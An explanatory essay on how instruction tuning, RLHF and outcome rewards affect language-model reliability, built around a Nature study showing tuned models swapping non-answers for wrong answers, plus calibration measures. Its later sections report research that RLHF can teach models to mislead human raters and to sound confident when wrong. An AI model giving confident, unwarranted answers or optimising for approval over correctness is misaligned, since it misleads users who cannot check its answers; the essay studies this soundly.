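# How RLHF and instruction tuning affect the reliability of language models

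## How models are trained to follow instructions, and what makes an answer reliable

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions and carry out requests. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI said it used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022, and the leading chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

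Post-training makes models far more useful, but it can also change how they respond when they have no good answer. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and why it happens. A model that has only been pretrained often responds to a hard question with text that doesn't answer it. After post-training, the same model usually produces something that looks like an answer but is sometimes false. Judging this tradeoff requires knowing what each training stage rewards and measuring false answers separately from missing ones.

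### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 base model, also named Bush, but it gave the dates of his two terms and stopped after two sentences.

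The usual first step of post-training is instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but only on these pairs. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for the field, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them machine-written.

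Instruction tuning trains the model, token by token, towards one particular response per prompt. Comparisons between responses add information that this training lacks about which other responses would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible.

### Learning from comparisons

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, so developers can collect comparisons in bulk. They then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

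$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices people made as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

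Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models matched their choices at about the same rate, so a reward model's score predicted one contractor's preferences roughly as well as another contractor's judgment would. A response's truthfulness affects this score only to the extent that contractors notice it and care about it. The researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

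With a reward model in hand, the developers turn to reinforcement learning, which means letting the model generate responses and shifting it towards those that score well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's own responses. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as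 their behavior diverges. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text people compared, and if the model moves too far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, training can produce responses that score highly but are bad.

The objective has an exact solution, and it shows how hard a small preference can push:

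$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the starting model, when asked about an obscure village, says "I don't know" 80% of the time and makes a confident guess 20% of the time. Raters somewhat prefer confident guesses, so a guess scores 2 points more. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a guess rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the model now guesses 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it guesses 93% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ only 29%. If raters preferred "I don't know", the same formula would make guessing less frequent. The direction of the change therefore depends on the raters' preferences, not on the formula, and its size depends on both those preferences and $\beta$.

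In practice, developers only approximate this solution, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and changes the model in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

Rafailov and colleagues developed a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When they substituted this into the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra term cancelled. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the pairs, making each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. DPO still relies on the same human choices, including any flaws in them.

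### Rewards for the final answer

In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check the result, so training can use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines this reward as 1 if a checker finds the answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm that goes with it most often is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO needs an additional network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a given prompt. GRPO drops it. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question, scores each, and compares each with the group:

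$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and its advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, determines how strongly training encourages the response, or discourages it if the advantage is negative. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and took its scores from a reward model. With an outcome reward, each score is either one or zero.

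If two of eight responses are correct, five are wrong, and one is "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. "I don't know" also has −0.58, because the checker gives it zero as well. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the signal for improvement disappears. So on questions the model never answers correctly, this reward neither discourages bluffing nor encourages admitting ignorance. One later variant filters out such questions. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several other refinements, including a version that does not divide by the standard deviation, and adds that these approaches still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

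Outcome rewards became prominent with DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that these rewards alone brought out long written chains of reasoning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, the model's reasoning stage used only rule-based rewards, but a later stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of what pretraining took, and writes that the share has grown dramatically since. By 2026 a leading model goes through many rounds of training that mix all these methods. It is therefore hard to check a claim that "RLHF" caused some behaviour in a current model, unless someone has compared the model before and after the RLHF stage.

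### Correct, avoidant or wrong

Accuracy counts correct responses and groups all others together. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies responses as correct, avoidant or incorrect. Avoidant responses include deliberate abstentions such as "I don't know", refusals on ethical grounds, and text that wanders off without answering, which base models often produce.

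Prudence is the share of responses that are either correct or avoidant. The error share of non-correct responses is the number of wrong responses divided by the total number of wrong and avoidant ones. It measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of none when it fails to give a correct one. Zhou and colleagues call this ultracrepidarianism, from an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

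Suppose a base model and its tuned version are given the same 100 questions. The numbers are invented, but they change in the same direction as those Zhou and colleagues measured in models released between 2020 and 2023.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 50 |
| Avoidant | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 50% |
| Prudence | 70% | 55% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 43% (30 of 70) | 90% (45 of 50) |

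After tuning, the model gives 35 fewer avoidant responses, 20 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. This improves accuracy but reduces prudence. Among the questions each model attempted, the share answered correctly hardly changes, from 30 of 60 (50%) for the base model to 50 of 95 (53%) for the tuned model. If a correct answer earns one point and avoidance earns none, the tuned model scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.33 points. The right penalty may well be lower than that for trivia or a first draft, but it is far higher for the dose of a drug.

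None of these figures is enough to judge a model by itself. A model that refuses everything has a prudence of 100% and is useless. Part of the base model's 70% came from rambling, which protects the user from a false belief but is not the same as declining to answer. The error share can rise even as the number of errors falls. A better model with 80 correct, 2 avoidant and 18 wrong responses also has an error share of 90%, but it makes fewer errors than either model in the table.

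### Confidence and calibration

The three outcomes don't distinguish between a wrong answer to which the model gave a probability of 51% and one to which it gave 99%. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which chat users normally don't see. It can also mean verbalised confidence, which the model states in words or as a percentage. The two can differ for the same answer.

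The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give it as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence (they use ten, each ten percentage points wide). $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the fraction of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Say a model gives 40 answers. It gives 30 of them with 90% confidence, and 21 of those, or 70%, are correct, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 10 with 60% confidence, and 5 are correct, a gap of 0.10. Then

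$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{30}{40}\times 0.20 + \tfrac{10}{40}\times 0.10 = 0.175$$

On average, then, confidence and accuracy differ by 17.5 percentage points, and here every gap reflects overconfidence. The ECE does not record the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model could have the same value.

A low ECE does not make a model informative. One that gives 50% confidence to every answer, and is right half the time, has an ECE of zero and offers no help in telling good answers from bad. The Brier score catches this:

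$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A lower score is better. A correct answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Of the 40 answers above, 26 are correct, but nine confident errors account for most of the Brier score of 0.2525. Assigning 50% confidence to every answer would give a slightly better score of 0.25.

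Researchers calculate ECE in different ways. For multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include the model's confidence in all four options, three of which are always false. Other studies include only the option the model picks, so the two kinds of ECE are not comparable.

### Wrong, wrong without warning, and wrong where nobody expects it

Zhou and colleagues give the example "Add 3913 and 92", to which the answer is 4,005. If a model replies 4,015, that counts as an error under both accuracy and prudence.

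A wrong answer that comes with a warning, such as "Probably 4,015, but check it", is still wrong but much less likely to mislead. The answer itself can also warn the reader if the mistake is easy to see. To find out how often people catch mistakes, Zhou and colleagues showed participants model outputs and asked them to mark each as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or to say that they were unsure. The danger is that people mark a wrong output as correct. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. Anyone can check whether an unscrambled word uses the right letters, but few people can say offhand which is the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea. Well-calibrated token probabilities don't protect readers unless some of that uncertainty appears in the text.

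Reliability also depends on whether a model fails where users expect it to. Early models failed even at 20 + 183, so nobody used them for sums, and their errors did little harm. When a model can add 50-digit numbers, people are tempted to use it as a calculator, and they don't expect it to get 3913 + 92 wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely a model's successes follow the order from easy to hard, which they call difficulty concordance. For most tasks, they ranked questions by a simple stand-in for difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and used a survey to pick the stand-ins that best matched what people expect to be hard. They used human ratings of difficulty directly only for the science questions. Concordance is perfect when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. If a model answers only the easier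 half of questions correctly, a user can avoid giving it hard ones, but if it answers a random half correctly, the user has to check even the easiest answers.

Changing a question's wording can also unexpectedly change whether a model answers correctly. A model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" may succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Zhou and colleagues therefore put every question in 15 phrasings and measured prompting stability, the probability that a response stays correct, or stays not correct, when only the phrasing changes. They also measured stability for prudence, because rephrasing can turn an abstention into a false answer.

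## The view that training for helpfulness replaces non-answers with wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues designed these measures to test the common assumption that people find it easier to predict and work around models' mistakes as models grow more powerful and follow instructions better. They argue in a September 2024 *Nature* paper that this did not happen between 2020 and 2023. Newer models answered more questions correctly and gave far fewer non-answers, but wrong answers took the place of many non-answers. Models still made errors on easy questions, and people who checked the responses often missed them.

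The researchers suspect that developers' aims are partly responsible for the change. A model looks less diligent when it responds that it can't add two 100-digit numbers than when it gives a plausible sum, and post-training has usually penalised answers that hedge. They cite developers who aimed to build models that are "never evasive". They consider this explanation likely but did not test it, because their tests looked at whether the change occurred and whether it came from post-training or from model size.

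### The models and the questions

The study covers models from OpenAI, Meta and BigScience, an open research collaboration. Zhou and colleagues distinguish scaling (more parameters, data and computation) from what they call shaping (instruction tuning, RLHF and output moderation).

| Family | Base models | Shaped models | Kind of shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4 | 6 | Supervised tuning in two models, RLHF in four, with output moderation in the last three |
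| LLaMA (Meta) | 7 | 3 | RLHF and safety training |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 6 | 6 | Instruction tuning only |

These 32 models run from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both from 2023. Each of them faced five sets of questions:

| Questions | Number | Stand-in for difficulty | Example, with the share of people expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Carries in the sum | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
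| Anagrams | 1,570 | Letters | Unscramble "ngiotuq" (50%) |
| Geography | 2,341 | Obscurity of the city | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92%) |
| Science | About 1,540 | Human ratings | What shining a light through a diamond can do (37%) |
| Text transformation | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing | Extract the domain from an email address (39%) |

The percentages are based on the first of two surveys, which asked about expected difficulty. The researchers fitted a logistic curve that converts each stand-in for difficulty into people's estimate of the percentage who would fail. This puts sums and anagrams on one scale. Most participants were not experts, so the percentages are high for specialised material.

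The researchers took the 15 phrasings of each question from textbooks, exams and the web, or modelled them on such sources. The models gave about 4.2 million responses, too many to read, so the researchers used simple text-matching rules to sort them into correct, avoidant and wrong. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. They also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a company normally gives its chatbot.

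### Separating size from post-training

Comparing the GPT models cannot show whether size or post-training caused a change, because OpenAI altered more than one thing between generations and did not disclose the size of GPT-4. The LLaMA and BLOOM families make it easier to separate the two effects. Meta released LLaMA-2 in three sizes, each as a base model and as a chat model. BigScience released BLOOM in six sizes, each with an instruction-tuned version called BLOOMz. Both models in a pair share the same pretraining, so a difference between them should come from what the developers did afterwards. Comparing base models of different sizes within a family shows the effect of scale alone.

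BLOOM and BLOOMz are a close but imperfect match. Instruction tuning added about 2% to the computation used to train the largest BLOOM model, which is too little to count as scaling. But the researchers had to compress the largest BLOOMz to fit it on their hardware, while they ran the corresponding base model through an outside service.

Plots of the outcomes against training computation showed that the shaped models avoided questions much less than the base models and gave many more wrong answers. Larger base models also avoided questions less than smaller ones, getting more right but also considerably more wrong. Post-training therefore speeds up a change that begins in pretraining.

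The shift from avoidance to error can happen without human raters who prefer confident answers. BigScience used no human comparisons or reward model to train BLOOMz, yet Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern in the BLOOM family as in the other two. Such raters may still make the problem worse.

### From avoidance to error

The change is largest in the GPT family. Avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, the first model in the series with RLHF, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same way, but less. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature* that models "are answering almost everything these days", as Landymore reports in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds*.

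The result does not depend on measuring errors as a share of non-correct responses, a share that can rise even if a model makes no additional errors. Zhou and colleagues also measured wrong answers as a share of all responses. That share did not fall as models grew, and shaped models were less prudent than base models by this measure too.

Someone who can easily check an answer may still accept more errors in return for more correct answers. The researchers object that users can't tell when to check.

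### Errors on easy questions

Users could trust a model on easy questions and check its answers on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the difficulty people expected rose, with high correlations everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. They suggest using difficulty as a warning sign where a model's own confidence is unavailable or where training has made it less reliable, as they believe RLHF does.

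A model's accuracy can fall steadily as questions get harder even if the model is unreliable on the easiest ones. Suppose a model gets 70% of the easiest questions right, and its accuracy declines steadily to 10% on the hardest. Difficulty predicts its accuracy perfectly, but it still fails on 30% of the easiest questions. The researchers therefore measure difficulty concordance by how sharply success drops. If accuracy follows a falling logistic curve, their measure is the steepest slope $x$ of that curve, rescaled to $100\,x/(x+1)$.

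By this standard, none of the three families improved. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, after a correction for guessing on the science questions. The GPT models failed on easy anagrams, geography questions and text transformations. The one exception was GPT-4, which answered science questions almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. On the other tasks, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

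A model can lose concordance without getting any more easy questions wrong. If its accuracy stays at 80% on easy questions and rises from 0% to 60% on hard ones, the model has improved, but its accuracy now drops less between easy and hard questions. "Less reliable" in the paper's title means that the model's success on hard questions now encourages people to trust it with easy ones, where it still makes mistakes. It does not mean that GPT-4 was worse at simple sums than GPT-3.

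In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of this mismatch that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the study, presents the results as evidence against this prediction. They are, but only for models up to mid-2023, a year after he made it.

### Why flat avoidance leaves no safe range

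Errors on hard questions would matter less if models declined most of those questions, because users could then take getting an answer as a sign that it was right. Zhou and colleagues checked whether models avoid questions more often as difficulty rises and found that they mostly do not. Avoidance correlated weakly with difficulty for the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, and for a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing.

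Some invented numbers show why this matters. The last column gives the chance that an answer is right, once the model has given one.

| | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 70 | 5 | 25 | 74% |
| Hard questions, flat avoidance | 10 | 5 | 85 | 11% |
| Hard questions, rising avoidance | 10 | 80 | 10 | 50% |

If a model declines hard questions no more often than easy ones, its answers to both look alike, but its answers to hard questions are about one-seventh as likely to be right. If it declines more often as questions get harder, it doesn't answer more questions correctly, but the answers it does give are much more reliable. A model is safe to use on a range of questions if it is always right within that range or declines whenever it would be wrong. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which either condition held.

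Yael Moros-Daval, a member of the team, has since worked on building such a range from outside the model. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a rule that replaces an answer with "I don't know" when an estimate of the model's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Earlier work judged such rules by overall accuracy. She also wants to know which questions they remove, because a rule that removes trivial questions and keeps hard ones could raise average accuracy and still leave users unable to tell which answers to trust.

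### Whether people catch the errors

If neither the question nor the model gives a warning, the user has to find the mistake in the answer. In their second survey, Zhou and colleagues measured how well people do this by comparing participants' verdicts on the outputs with the true classification at each level of difficulty.

The dangerous mistake of accepting a wrong answer was rare enough to ignore only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. For the other tasks, no level of difficulty had both few model errors and few human oversights. Participants recognised that hard questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. Landymore reports that people misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. That range includes correct answers that people rejected, so the rate at which they accepted wrong answers may be different.

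The participants were again mostly laypeople, and a chemist would surely catch more errors in chemistry. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, so a lay sample is a reasonable test of ordinary use. It is a weaker test of use in a hospital or law firm, where the person checking the answers has relevant training.

### The same question in different words

Stability across phrasings is the measure on which post-training did best. Zhou and colleagues define it for correctness as

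$$s_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{correct under } p' \mid \text{correct under } p) + P(\text{not correct under } p' \mid \text{not correct under } p)\Big)$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are two phrasings of the same question, picked at random. Take two questions, one that a model answers correctly in 12 of the 15 phrasings and one that it answers correctly in 3. A correct response comes from the first question with a probability of 12/15, and in that case a new phrasing succeeds 12 times in 15. It comes from the second with a probability of 3/15, and then a new phrasing succeeds only 3 times in 15. The first term is therefore $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. By symmetry the second term is the same, so $s_c$ is 0.68. The lowest possible value is 0.5, which a model gets if its success rate across phrasings is the same for every question. The researchers stretch the range from 0.5 to 1 into a scale from 0 to 100,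 on which this model gets 36.

Shaped models were more stable than base models across prompt phrasings, in both correctness and prudence. GPT-3 and the base LLaMA models could do some of the easy tasks, but only when the prompt happened to be phrased the right way. Post-training made that ability available to people who ask in ordinary words, which is a large part of a model's usefulness. However, a model also counts as stable if it gives a wrong answer under every phrasing, so part of a gain in stability may be errors that rewording can't fix.

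Models remained somewhat sensitive to phrasing at every level of difficulty. Certain phrasings produced fewer errors than average on hard questions but more on easy ones, so someone who tests a phrasing on a hard question and then uses it for everything could get more errors on the easy ones. *The language of prompting* (2023) similarly found that instruction tuning made models more robust to changes of wording overall, but that their scores could still vary by more than five percentage points, even on kinds of task included in the tuning.

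### Was the lost avoidance ever caution?

The most serious objection to the argument is that much of the base models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than a sign of caution. A base model that responds to an anagram with more anagrams is not avoiding the puzzle because it is too hard. When tuning replaces such text with attempts, some right and some wrong, the model has started doing the task without becoming less cautious.

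The choice of phrasings made this difference larger. All 15 were instructions or questions that one person might put to another, which suits tuned models. A base model usually needs a different kind of prompt, one that opens with several solved examples, to answer in the same form as those examples. With such prompts, the base models would probably have avoided answering less often and made more errors, so the gap between them and the tuned models would have been smaller.

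Zhou and colleagues anticipated part of this. They sorted the avoidant responses by type and found that shaped models produced less text that missed the question and more responses amounting to "I don't know." They call this a positive trend, but it was not consistent, and deliberate abstention increased far too little to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

That answer is sound if the concern is what reaches the user. Rambling wastes a reader's time without giving them a false belief, whereas a fluent wrong answer can do real damage, regardless of what happened inside either model. It does not support the stronger claim, common in press coverage, that models could once recognize their limits and then lost that ability. Mike Hicks, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, said the newer models' behavior "looks to me like what we would call bullshitting", according to Landymore. That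 description fits the fluent wrong answers, but the older models' rambling was no more honest.

Some of the prompts also discouraged abstention. Zhou and colleagues' example prompts for text transformation ask for only the requested output, with no explanation. A model that follows this instruction cannot say that it is unsure, and the better a model is at following instructions, the less likely it is to break this one. The study therefore measures what models do by default and doesn't show how often they would have declined if the prompt had allowed it.

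### Reactions from other researchers

Four outside experts commented on the paper in a report published alongside it, Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). None disputed the measurements. Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid said the measurements confirmed what he already suspected. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the work rigorous but noted that the human participants were not experts.

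Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also at the Open University of Catalonia, objected that anagrams, sums and facts about cities are particularly hard for language models, and doubted that many people use the models for such tasks. Models process text in tokens that often span several letters, so unscrambling letters is an odd test of general ability. His objection applies less to the text transformations, which cover 73 office-like tasks such as shortening a conference agenda or alphabetising a patient's prescriptions. GPT and LLaMA models failed on easy examples of those as well.

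The experts' main reservation was the age of the models. The journal received the paper in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, because their developers had built them much like their predecessors. He did not expect them to hold for o1, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier and trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. He tried o1-preview on the paper's example prompts and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. The researchers list reasoning methods and external tools among the things they left out, and a calculator alone would remove most of the addition errors.

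### Newer models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues addressed the age of the models in their study by collecting examples from four 2024 models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In one example, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs a third m, instead of "yummy". Llama 3.1 also failed on an anagram of "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1%, o1-mini and o1-preview often reasoned for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer without indicating that they could not do the task.

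The collection shows that these failures still occurred, but it gives no rates, and the researchers call it anecdotal. Haya Coll's trial of o1-preview is just as informal. The two don't conflict, because a model can fail much less often than GPT-4 and still fail often enough for someone to collect a page of examples. The examples of sensitivity to wording are the weakest, since each consists of one phrasing that worked and one that didn't. The researchers ran every model except Llama 3.1 in its public chat interface, where the same prompt can produce different answers, so a single pair can't separate the effect of wording from chance. The Universitat Politècnica de València press release says that the researchers "found" these problems in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrongly suggests that they measured the problems systematically.

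The best evidence on models from 2025 concerns their stability across variants of a task. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on 541 tasks that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They made ten variants of each task and counted the task as passed only if the model succeeded on all ten. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks but about 78% under this stricter test, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo had a relative drop of 54.7%.

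GPT-5 is steadier than its drop suggests. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of success on each variant, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It does better than that because its failures cluster in particular tasks, and it is steady on most others. Some variants also change the task itself, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", so they test more than wording. With those cautions, the results extend the pattern Zhou and colleagues found up to 2023, in which newer models are more stable but not fully stable. Dong and colleagues tested formatting and length rather than facts, and their pass-or-fail scoring cannot show whether wrong answers have replaced non-answers.

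Testing that in current models would require comparing base and tuned versions of the same model and sorting each response into one of three outcomes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) comes close in its choice of models. It audits fifteen open models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, including five base versions, across several prompts. But the base versions appear only in supplementary analyses, and the main claims concern only tuned models.

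Training a model to sound warmer can by itself make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that compares models before and after this training on questions with checkable answers. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Because each model is compared with its own earlier version, the training very likely caused the increase. The starting models already behaved like assistants, so the extra errors can't come from replacing rambling with answers. They suggest a second way in which training a model to please people can reduce its accuracy.

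## The view that human approval rewards answers that sound right

Raters can't always check the answers they compare. Someone choosing between two responses about a rare disease may not know which is correct and may have only a minute to decide, so they rely on visible qualities such as whether a response is fluent, sounds confident and agrees with the user. Good answers often have these qualities too. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices learns to score these qualities along with the substance, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model to produce both. The model can then produce a fluent, confident response even when it has no correct answer to give.

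Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the cost of checking answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Developers want correct answers, but establishing correctness can take several experts with no time limit. Developers can only afford individual raters who are in a hurry, and the reward model learns to imitate their approval. Training can then raise both the reward model's score and the raters' approval without making the answers more correct.

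This would help explain why people accepted so many wrong answers in the *Nature* study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. It can't explain the whole shift from avoidance to error, which also occurred in BLOOMz.

### What a bonus for tone does

Suppose a reward model scores the content of an answer and adds a bonus $b$ if the tone is confident. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, the score for content cancels between a confident and a hedged version of the same answer:

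$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{confident})}{\pi^*(\text{hedged})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{confident})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{hedged})}\; e^{\,b/\beta}$$

With $b/\beta = 2$, the odds of a confident tone rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that sounded confident 50% of the time now does so 88% of the time. This factor doesn't depend on correctness, so the increase is the same for right and wrong answers. A reward model that also rewards correctness makes right answers more common, but the remaining wrong ones sound just as confident.

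Training does the most damage if the model's tone used to be informative. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, both before and after training. Before training, it sounds confident on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so a confident answer is right 80% of the time. After training with $b/\beta = 2$, it sounds confident on 97% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so a confident answer is right only 60% of the time. The share of wrong answers that sound unsure, and so warn the reader, falls from 80% to 35%.

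The formula can't show whether real reward models pay such a bonus, or whether they also pay it for wrong answers.

### Raters mark down hedging

Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, expected raters to favour certainty. They searched the responses in four preference datasets behind an open reward model from OpenAssistant for phrases of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Phrases of certainty were slightly rarer in chosen responses (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), and hedges were also rarer in chosen responses (4.47%, against 5.02%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

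So the raters were biased against expressions of doubt, and they rated plain statements with no comment on their reliability highest. Readers take such statements as confident. In one experiment, 25 participants saw a hard question about a capital city and only the opening words of a reply, then decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening contained a hedge, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

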